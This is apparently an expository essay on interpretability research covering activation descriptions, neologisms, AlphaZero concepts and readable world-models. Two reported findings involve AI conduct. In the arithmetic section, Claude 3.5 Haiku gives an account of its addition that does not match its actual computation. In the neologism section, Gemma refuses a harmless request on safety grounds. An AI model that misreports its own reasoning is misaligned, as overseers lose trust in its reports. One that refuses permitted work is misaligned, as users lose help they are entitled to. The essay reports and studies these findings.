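Training can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, always at a distance of 1 from the centre. The statement "it points east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor then guesses east, it will be exactly right half the time and exactly opposite the other half, giving squared distances of 0 and 4, which average 2. Without the statement, guessing east gives squared distances of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so training doesn't reward the true statement.

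Lek and colleagues changed the training to avoid this problem. Their reconstructor also receives a blurred version of the activation and uses the description to remove the blur. In the compass example, the statement would now be useful if the blurred reading were somewhere between north and east. On three open models, this version kept most of the gains in usefulness, while unsupported claims increased less. The reward still does not measure whether a claim is true.

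Even a good reconstruction leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and each autoencoder covers only one layer. The missing part could still be important. The J-space, for example, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, but without it the model can hardly answer a question in two steps.

#### How much to trust the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the descriptions for themes, and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words, since these are more often true. It seems reasonable to treat the results as hypotheses to check by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. The method can often identify roughly what an activation is about, but a person who relied on its details to predict the model's behaviour would often go wrong.

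In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that a set of extensions to the method led to fewer false claims. Some of these extensions draw on several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some purposes. Mossing co-wrote the original paper, so this isn't a fully independent check.

Using the Jacobian lens and the autoencoder together gives some extra assurance, though less than two unrelated methods would. As Nanda points out, both rely on how the model's activations relate to its vocabulary, so they could make the same mistakes.

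### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much simpler than tracing its computation, but the two can give different accounts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate total, while another determined that the last digit was 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

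Dehaene and Naccache compare this finding with cases in which people invent an explanation of their own mental processes. The students who said "Tide" are a close parallel. A list of word pairs had influenced their answer, but they said they chose Tide because their mother used it. Their explanation and the model's were both plausible, and both probably came from general knowledge about how people do such things. The model learned to describe addition from its training text, which must have contained many descriptions of carrying. It learned to add by whatever method helped it predict the next token, and nothing in its training required the description to match that method.

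Models can do better when asked about a concept in the J-space than when asked about a method. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. The model named the right word in most trials, although its answer already began with a claim to have noticed something, so it only had to say what. Even so, the result fits the pattern in people, who can often report the considerations they weighed but not what made them like one option more than another.

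The same split appears in the calculation that produced 21, 42 and 49. Those intermediate results were in the J-space, where the model could have reported them, but the procedure that turned 4 and 17 into 21 did not appear on the list. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that such a gap between a model's reports and its workings is general, but say there is not yet enough evidence.

Neither of Anthropic's two methods would have revealed the circle the small network uses for addition. The Jacobian lens can list the numbers a model has worked out, and an autoencoder might produce a description of the model as adding. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how a model's representations are arranged geometrically or what algorithm it follows. Researchers still have to trace the calculation to find that out.

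## Concepts for which people have no word

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders may both miss a concept that English has no good way of expressing. Models could well have such concepts, because training rewards useful distinctions whether or not anyone has named them. But people can be without a word for a concept in three quite different ways:

- They lack the concept but could learn it. Roman accountants had no zero to calculate with, but someone could have taught them.
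- They understand the parts of the concept, but the whole is too long or intricate for a human mind to hold. A tax rule with ten million interacting exceptions would be like this.
- They could never have the concept, however long they studied and whoever helped them. A dog is presumably in this position with prime numbers.

A concept for which people have no word may be missing, meaning people could learn it but haven't yet; unwieldy, meaning it has too many details to keep in mind; or closed, meaning human minds can't grasp it. Better teaching would help with a missing concept, and a good approximation might help with an unwieldy one, but nothing would help with a closed one. A researcher who can't make sense of a pattern in a network can't tell at first which kind of concept it represents.

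### Coining words for a model

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and AI systems don't share. It compares these concepts to the Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly the cosy warmth of good company, which English speakers can understand but have no single word for.

A useful new word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. A new word can also keep people from assuming too quickly that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would mark the name to show that it refers to the machine's version of sentiment,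 which probably differs from the human one.

They mostly accept the objection that people can already describe any concept with enough words, but reply that long descriptions are hard to think with. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to come up with "houseboat". Their argument is therefore about concepts people lack, and perhaps also about unwieldy ones that a name would turn into a single chunk. The title suggests a stronger claim, but the argument doesn't imply that there are concepts people can't understand.

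#### Training a single word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added a new word to a language model's vocabulary, put it into ordinary requests, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word in the model's input. Each training example contained a request, one response with the desired quality and one without it. Because every other weight stayed fixed, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't used.

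In two experiments, researchers taught human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. They first asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, and Gemma never complied on the test questions. When they replaced the word "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length, Gemma complied much more often.

The second experiment was about variety. Gemma had to find a hidden whole number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries with probability

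1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69

but Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20%. A new word trained to call for a different response made its guesses much more varied, and its chance of success rose sharply.

These words convey human concepts to a machine, but interpretability requires the reverse. In a third experiment, Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them itself, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The word should therefore mean "good by Gemma's standards". When the researchers used it to ask for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. But the average scores for the two kinds of response differed only slightly,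 at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and a dislike of refusals is a familiar concept.

#### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple qualities and then asked a newer Gemma model to explain them. The training included examples of each word in use but no definitions. Even so, when explaining the word for wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

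To test an explanation, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained:

share of the gap closed = (result with explanation − normal result) / (result in training examples − normal result)

For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. An explanation that brought the average down to 10 would close (10 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 79% of the gap.

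| Quality | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations did almost as well as the words, but they are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Another AI system, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to a dozen questions that each contained the new word. If the word made Gemma's answers short, Gemini could have inferred "short" from their length. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

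The explanation for wrong answers also includes, among other things, an instruction to reply with a random string of characters. The explanation did better than the training examples (127%), but a random string is a non-answer rather than a wrong answer. Like an autoencoder's reconstruction score, the test measures whether a text has the right effect, not whether it is true.

When asked for a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". The researchers took this for a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that an ordinary request for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may fit the learned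 concept better than the researchers' own label. People did not have this usage, but they can pick it up as soon as someone points it out (perhaps a "lack answer" is one that lacks detail).

One concept in the follow-up is closer to being unwieldy. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Requests with this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that included five examples instead. The definition is easy to understand, but nobody could tell which answers fit it without running Gemini.

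Researchers also chose what each word would be trained on, so they could not coin a word for something nobody has thought of until they had found it.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because people have studied it for centuries and machines play it much better. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for such concepts and then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

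#### Finding and filtering the concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations at every step. They then looked for a direction v that gave the preferred continuation the higher score throughout:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

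Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the preferred and the rejected continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations were (3, 1) and (4, 2) at two steps of the preferred continuation and (1, 2) and (2, 3) at the same steps of the rejected one. The first number is higher on the preferred continuation both times and the second is lower, so the direction could be (1, 0), which picks out the first number. The researchers favoured directions like this, with as few non-zero numbers as possible. Such a direction might represent something the plan increases, like the activity of the pieces. They reversed the inequality to find things a plan avoids.

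The researchers focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these should involve concepts learned late in training. They then applied two filters.

The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions in which the same direction favoured the preferred plan, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A student trained on positions that shared a concept improved faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

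The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving under 2% of the original candidates (0.024 × 0.729).

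The novelty filter measures what appears in human games, so a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could be wrongly counted as new.

#### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues wanted the concepts to be just out of the learners' reach, and a beginner may have no hope of grasping a concept that a champion almost can. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

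| Player | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is decent but far from overwhelming evidence of improvement.

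It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, but think players this strong do so anyway. The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions. A better experiment would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and test whether they improved as much.

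One player went from zero out of four to two out of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, lets Black attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, although White appears to have wasted a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen (conventionally worth 9 points) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together) and get the better position. If the pawn had stayed at home, White would be losing. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

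Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what these two plans have in common. They suggest that both exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes while improving White's pieces, but warn that this may not capture the whole idea. If the player did learn the concept, they learned it as chick sexers learn theirs, well enough to use but not to explain.

The study is good evidence that people lack some of a superhuman system's concepts but could learn them. It can't show what proportion of the system's concepts are like this, because the researchers kept only those that a weaker network could learn from a small set of examples. Many of the rejected candidates would have been familiar concepts or quirks of a single position, so a rejected concept wasn't necessarily too hard for people.

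### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues consider a more radical possibility. They define M as the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

X = M \ H

and its members are xeno-representations. (The backslash means "without".)

When a model represents a concept for which people have no word, researchers might know where the representation occurs, which inputs produce it and what happens when they remove it, and still be unable to say what the model is distinguishing. Scholars are in a similar position with Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. They can catalogue its signs and see which ones occur together, but they can't read it.

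Pierucci and colleagues would look for a xeno-representation by finding a pattern that recurs in many contexts and has specific, repeatable effects, but for which every attempted label is weak or unstable. This is a sensible way to find things that people don't yet understand. It doesn't show whether the concept is missing, unwieldy or closed, since a label can be unstable just because nobody has had the right idea. The circle in the network that learned modular addition would have qualified as a xeno-representation for someone who knew no trigonometry, but would have stopped qualifying once they learned it.

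The definition has the same ambiguity. Pierucci and colleagues present their idea as stronger than that of concepts people could understand on encountering them, which suggests they mean closed concepts. But X contains everything for which people currently have no adequate concept, including concepts they could learn next week. Pierucci and colleagues also hope that people will eventually understand some of these representations.

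All their examples are hypothetical, and most seem learnable. One is a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter, which they agree is odd but easy to describe. Another responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, and an exception that changes how a legal rule should be read. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all three, and the model's version might be more precise. People could perhaps learn that version from examples, as the grandmasters apparently did.

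Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two lists of numbers have a midpoint. For example, (1, 2) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 4). The model therefore has some activation halfway between the two concepts, but they point out that it is interesting only if the model does something systematic with it.

#### Whether researchers find what they look for

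If networks can represent so many things, it is surprising that researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They argue that researchers find human concepts because they search for them, as they must when using a probe. Even when a method doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, they often judge it by whether people can name what it finds. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) add in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that researchers build simplified stand-ins for a model, and may then mistake the abstractions they used to build them for the model's own.

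This bias is real, but it doesn't make the familiar concepts an illusion. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a system that had never seen a human game. They could have found nothing, but they found many close matches. Searching for familiar concepts can also miss unfamiliar ones, but that isn't evidence that there are many to find.

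In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report some evidence of unfamiliar concepts in a chess-playing transformer with 270 million weights. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, as one of the video-game simulators did with the position of the ball, or that they have discarded information that is no longer needed.

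Pierucci and colleagues expect more unfamiliar concepts if developers train AI systems to cooperate with each other. They cite an experiment in which systems started out communicating in human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. The experiment shows that messages can become unreadable, but the concepts behind them might still be ordinary, as they usually are when people write in code.

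### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network has more possible distinctions than people have descriptions. A very small example shows how the argument works. Suppose a layer has six neurons, each of which is either on or off. It has 2⁶ = 64 possible states. Pierucci and colleagues count any set of states as a property, so "the first neuron is on" is the property shared by 32 of the 64. To specify a property, someone goes through the states and answers yes or no for each one. The number of properties is therefore

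2⁶⁴ = 18,446,744,073,709,551,616

People can write each of these properties as a string of 64 ones and zeros, but hardly any have a much shorter description. There are 2⁶⁴ properties and fewer than 2⁵⁴ strings of 53 digits or fewer, so any system of abbreviations can shorten fewer than one property in a thousand by more than ten digits.

If activations could take infinitely many values, some properties would have no finite description. The proof comes from the mathematician Georg Cantor. People could put all possible descriptions in an endless numbered list, shortest first, and also number an endless sequence of different states. They could then define a new property that includes state 1 exactly when the first description leaves it out, state 2 exactly when the second description leaves it out, and so on. Each description on the list would be wrong about at least one state, so none would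 fit the new property.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this, and say the remaining gap for real networks is between short descriptions and extremely long ones.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about trained models, because it applies equally to a mercury thermometer. If the height of the mercury can take infinitely many values, it has more possible properties than there are descriptions, but that is no reason to think a thermometer represents anything inexpressible. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most sets of states have no meaning for a model, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions outside human concepts.

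There is also good reason to think that every property a network uses has a finite description. A network is a finite program with a finite list of weights, which together specify exactly which states each part of it responds to. So every distinction a network draws can be described in terms of multiplication, addition and comparison, even if the description contains billions of numbers. The cardinality argument can therefore support at most the claim that some of a model's concepts may be unwieldy.

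Counting can't settle even that, because a property that looks complicated can have a simple description. In the layer of six neurons, for example, the property "an even number of neurons are on" contains 32 states scattered across the whole list, and written out it is 64 digits in no obvious order.

### Whether any concept is closed to people

Philosophers disagreed about closed concepts long before language models existed. In 1989 Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. He thought that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know their experiences only through introspection and their neurons only through observation, so he thought neither method could lead them to the link between the two. He considered the link itself natural and thought a different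 kind of mind might find it obvious.

*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* suggests that if people could find the limits of their own thinking, they could set aside the problems beyond them. But these limits are hard to test from the inside, because people would fail repeatedly at a problem whether they could never form the concept it needs or had not formed it yet.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn needs to show that people could not represent the true theory, not just that they would find it baffling. Physicists, for example, can write down quantum mechanics and use it to predict experiments very accurately, although many say they can't picture what it describes. People might likewise be able to use a machine's concept for prediction even if it never felt natural to them.

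The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. He argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. A machine might think faster and remember more, but in his view people can make up the difference with time, paper and computers of their own.

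A person with a pencil can carry out any calculation a network can. A language model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications to produce one token, which would take a person about 32 years at one per second without stopping. The person would then have the token but might have no idea why the model produced it. So being able to carry out a calculation isn't enough for understanding, as Deutsch would presumably agree. People also need an explanation that is short enough to follow, or that divides into steps that are. If a concept has no such explanation, it is unwieldy, and Deutsch's optimism is of little practical use.

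McGinn's argument also fits networks poorly. He claims that people lack a basic concept needed to understand consciousness, but they already have the concept of every basic operation in a network. They therefore have the vocabulary to describe whatever the network builds out of these operations, though the description might be too long to understand.

Donald Davidson questioned whether it makes sense to speak of concepts that people could never translate. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that people can treat a creature's sounds as language only if they can interpret many of them, which requires assuming that the creature is mostly right about a world it shares with them. If they could translate none of the sounds, they would have no reason to think the creature had concepts and wasn't just making noises. If they could translate some but not others, they would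 have no clear way to tell whether the creature had different concepts or just different beliefs.

Pierucci and colleagues could answer that networks provide evidence Davidson didn't consider. Researchers can change a pattern and observe the effects, so they can learn that it has a function without translating it. But people can learn that the metal strip in a thermostat has a function in the same way. To call a pattern a representation of something, a researcher needs at least a rough idea of what it tracks.

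Davidson's argument is therefore strong against the possibility of a mind whose concepts are all alien, but much weaker against the possibility of a few unfamiliar concepts among many shared ones. The grandmasters could recognise AlphaZero's unnatural plans as plans because they shared the rest of chess with it. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so their unfamiliar concepts should also be related to many familiar ones.

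### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

In March 2026, Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argued that the most useful part of a language model is exactly the part that people can't explain. The main argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
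3. A set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that whatever makes language models better than expert systems must be what the rules leave out.

The fourth step is true of the expert systems that people built, mostly from interviews, but it doesn't follow that every possible set of rules is weaker. The soybean rules that a program inferred from examples were also readable, and they did better than the rules from interviews. A language model's own code and weights are a set of explicit instructions that matches the model perfectly. If such a list is too long to count as readable, the step becomes the claim that no list of readable length could match a language model. The history of expert systems doesn't prove that claim,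 though it may be true.

The second step relies on a narrow view of explanation. A little geometry explains the network that adds on a circle better than a list of answers for each pair of numbers does. And if researchers can predict most but not all of what a model does, they still understand a good deal about it.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would establish at most that the rules leave something out, not that they leave out the valuable part. A map of a mountain leaves out individual stones but usually shows what walkers need. What people can't explain about a model may include valuable intuition, but it may also include useless quirks, such as misbehaving when given an odd string of characters.

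Cheng also argues that an AI system couldn't provide the missing explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. This misreads the theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove or disprove some statements about arithmetic. It doesn't rule out self-description. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete code, and Gödel's proof relies on a system making statements about itself. Cheng objects that if a larger system explained the smaller one, someone would then have to explain the larger system. But people can test an explanation against the smaller system's behaviour without knowing how the larger one works.

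Cheng's argument about skill draws on the old Chinese story of Cook Ding, an extraordinarily skilled butcher. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle he used a moment before. Cheng argues that such knowledge is impossible to write down, because everything in it varies continuously and depends on everything else, whereas language and rules come in separate pieces. By the same argument, the knowledge in a language model could not be put into words either.

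Mathematics handles many cases of this kind. The planets all pull on each other continuously, and Newton's law of gravitation describes how in one line. Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle also relates quantities that vary continuously. The equations may be hard to solve, and reading them won't give anyone a butcher's skill, but they can be enough to predict what a butcher will do. Cheng anticipates this argument and replies that any such description is an approximation, like a mosaic copy of an oil painting, and that people can't be sure the missing detail doesn't matter. This is a fair worry, much like the worry that unexplained parts of a network could misbehave unnoticed, but it concerns the accuracy of the description, which can improve.

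Cheng's most useful evidence is other researchers' theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This fits the idea that a capable model is unwieldy as a whole. Under the theorem, the errors could still be rare or harmless, so an explanation could be good enough for a particular purpose. That depends on which inputs it gets wrong and whether people can recognise those inputs before they rely on it.

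## Writing a world-model in readable code

All the methods described so far try to explain a network after training. Researchers could instead try to build a world-model that people can read from the start. Ruthenis proposes searching for the shortest description of a large body of data in a language people already know, such as the programming language Python.

Ruthenis's earlier plan was to decipher trained networks. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that an advanced AI system's world-model should have a consistent format, because many other parts of the system have to look things up in it. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole world-model at once, much as scholars who had deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs could read untranslated inscriptions. The post also mentions evidence that current models aren't like this. After researchers edited a language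 model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. Ruthenis expected more capable systems to pool their knowledge in one place.

Under the 2025 agenda, researchers choose the notation themselves, so they don't have to work out a network's format. Ruthenis writes in *Research Agenda* that reading the result should be like understanding a vast computer program while learning new physics from a textbook. That would be a lot of work, but of a kind people know how to do.

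### Why the shortest description might be readable

Compression saves space by stating only once what several things have in common. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, of which 600 are toys, and 200 of the toys are cars. It takes 50 characters to describe what all toys have in common, another 80 to describe what toy cars have in common, and 20 for the details of each product. A list that repeats everything for each product needs

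600 × 50 + 200 × 80 + 1,000 × 20 = 66,000 characters

A shorter list defines "toy" and "toy car" once and gives each product a one-character label for its category:

50 + 80 + 1,000 × (1 + 20) = 21,130 characters

The shorter list contains a small hierarchy of concepts, although the only aim was to save space. Ruthenis expects a short description of cells, companies or planets to contain one too, assuming that the world is full of natural abstractions. If so, a program that compressed a large and varied body of data as much as possible would have to find them.

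Python may be a poor language for describing the world, though. The shortest program might start by defining a better notation and write everything else in it, and people could find that notation as hard to understand as a network's activations. Ruthenis replies that the definition also counts towards the program's length. Using a neural network as the definition would make the program long, because it would have to list every weight. If the world has the layered structure Ruthenis expects, it should take less code to introduce new terms in steps that are each simple and easy to grasp given the ones before.

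A reader could then start anywhere and trace the terms back to their definitions. Suppose the reader comes across the term q17 and finds these lines:

q9(m, d) = m / d²

q17(m, d, r) = q9(m, d − r) − q9(m, d + r)

The definition of q9 uses only ordinary arithmetic. Someone who knows physics may recognise q9 as the strength of gravity, apart from a constant, at a distance d from a mass m. So q17 is the difference in gravity between the near and far sides of an object with radius r, which raises tides. The reader can now move on to other terms that use q17.

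Ruthenis also reasons that if people could have discovered the better notation through decades of research, a chain of discoveries, each small enough for a person to make, would connect it to today's concepts. Compression should then find the simplest such chain. But the shortest chain may not be the easiest to follow. Textbooks help readers with repetition, examples and descriptive names, all of which add length. Ruthenis expects some "code-golfing", or writing the shortest possible code, but thinks practical adjustments could deal with it. Researchers could, for example, penalise code that is hard to read, though they would then need a measure of readability, which compression was supposed to make unnecessary.

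### What a change of language costs

The agenda relies on a basic theorem about description length. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program in the language U that outputs the data x. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, the invariance theorem states that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. To prove this, take the shortest program for x in V and put an interpreter in front of it, which is a program written in U that can run any program in V. The length of the interpreter is c. If the shortest program in some ideal notation has a billion characters, and a Python interpreter for that notation has 100,000, then the shortest Python program is at most 0.01% longer.

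For large amounts of data, then, requiring Python adds very little to the program's length. Ruthenis concludes that the extra computation would be fixed too, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't cover running time. An interpreter usually slows down every step, so the extra time grows as the program runs longer. The shortest program may also be too slow to use. For example, a short program can find the best opening move in chess by trying every possible game, but it wouldn't finish in the lifetime of the universe.

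The theorem also doesn't show how to find the shortest program. There are 2³⁰⁰ programs of just 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No general method is guaranteed to find the shortest one, because some candidates run forever and no method can identify all of those. In practice, Ruthenis would need a good approximation. Ruthenis points out that human brains build their world-models with reasonable resources, which is encouraging but doesn't show how to do it.

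The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the program is readable. The Python program in the proof is an interpreter followed by code in the other language. A person could understand all 100,000 characters of the interpreter and still have a billion characters of code in that language to read. Any hope that the program will be readable therefore depends entirely on Ruthenis's argument about locally simple steps.

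### Short programs that are hard to understand

Even if people understand every line of a program, they may not understand what it will do. The Collatz rule is a famous example. Start with any positive whole number n and run this code:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The Collatz program halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but 111 from 27, with the number climbing as high as 9,232. Mathematicians have spent more than 80 years trying to prove that every starting number leads to 1.

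A child could carry out each step of the definition, which fits on five lines. Yet definitions made of simple steps can have consequences that are very hard to foresee. A reader who traced every term in a world-model back to plain Python would know what each term meant, but might still need to run the program to make predictions.

A commenter on the agenda raised a more general version of this problem, which is that a language can make some things easy to understand without making everything easy to understand. The commenter noted that some Python programs are very hard to follow, and that shorter ones are sometimes harder than longer ones. Ruthenis agreed that the plan partly relies on the universe not requiring such programs to describe it. Physics offers some support for this assumption, because people have written its known laws in a few lines. But they still need computers to predict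 next week's weather from those laws.

A search can also produce a model that uses a readable language in an unintended way. Another forum writer imagines researchers who have written a simulator of chemistry and let a computer search for a starting arrangement of atoms that reproduces their observations. They hope to find, say, a diamond in it. But atoms can form a computer, so the search might find an arrangement containing a computer that runs a different, more efficient program and makes the right predictions. The researchers could identify every atom and still not learn where the diamonds are. The same could happen in Python, and penalising length would prevent it only if the indirect approach made the program longer.

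### Three unsolved subproblems

Ruthenis divides the search for a compact world-model into three subproblems. The most developed is learning concepts from measurements that are known to share some structure. The method in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* goes through every possible group of measurements and separates out the information that all members of each group share. Each additional measurement doubles the number of groups, so the full procedure is impossible to run on real data, and a practical version would need shortcuts.

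The method also has trouble with information that belongs to a group but not to any of its members. If someone flips two fair coins, neither coin alone is enough to tell whether the two match. The method would store "match" as a separate concept and use three bits to describe two bits of data, so its description would not be the shortest. Ruthenis admits that this is very inconvenient and has only a tentative answer. Ordinary concepts have the same problem, since a single atom is not enough to tell that it is part of a dog. Ruthenis's main argument assumes that the shortest description is also the well-organised one, which seems not to hold in these cases.

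Another subproblem, which Ruthenis calls "truesight", is recognising a known concept when it appears in a different form. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. It remains the same glider as it moves from cell to cell, so a system can't define it as a fixed set of cells. The system has to try different ways of representing the data until it finds a concept it recognises.

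That leaves the problem of deciding which data to learn from. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, explains that the other two subproblems each require the other to be solved first. A system can't learn the concept of a glider until it has collected examples of gliders, and it can't recognise examples until it has the concept. People seem to manage this through "research taste", a sense of which things are worth grouping together. Ruthenis calls the post "little more than a stub".

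A reader called Morpheus suggested directly seeking the knowledge that people need. For instance, someone who wants to enhance human intelligence genetically could learn genetics from a textbook, which is written to teach and not just to be short. Ruthenis replied that a general method is often easier to find than a special one, citing language models, which outperformed programs designed for particular language tasks. But language models became general by giving up the readability that Ruthenis wants to keep.

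### Objections to the plan

#### Program induction

Program induction, the search for programs that explain data, is an established field. A commenter who has co-written a paper in this area thought the plan would require a major revolution in the field, or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that a problem can look impossible with one set of tools and be manageable with another, just as travelling at 120 km/h might have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding before cars existed. The commenter agreed that this can happen but couldn't see what the new tools were, since the field has used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years. Ruthenis answered privately, partly because a very powerful compression algorithm could also help people build dangerous AI systems. This is understandable, but outsiders can't evaluate the answer.

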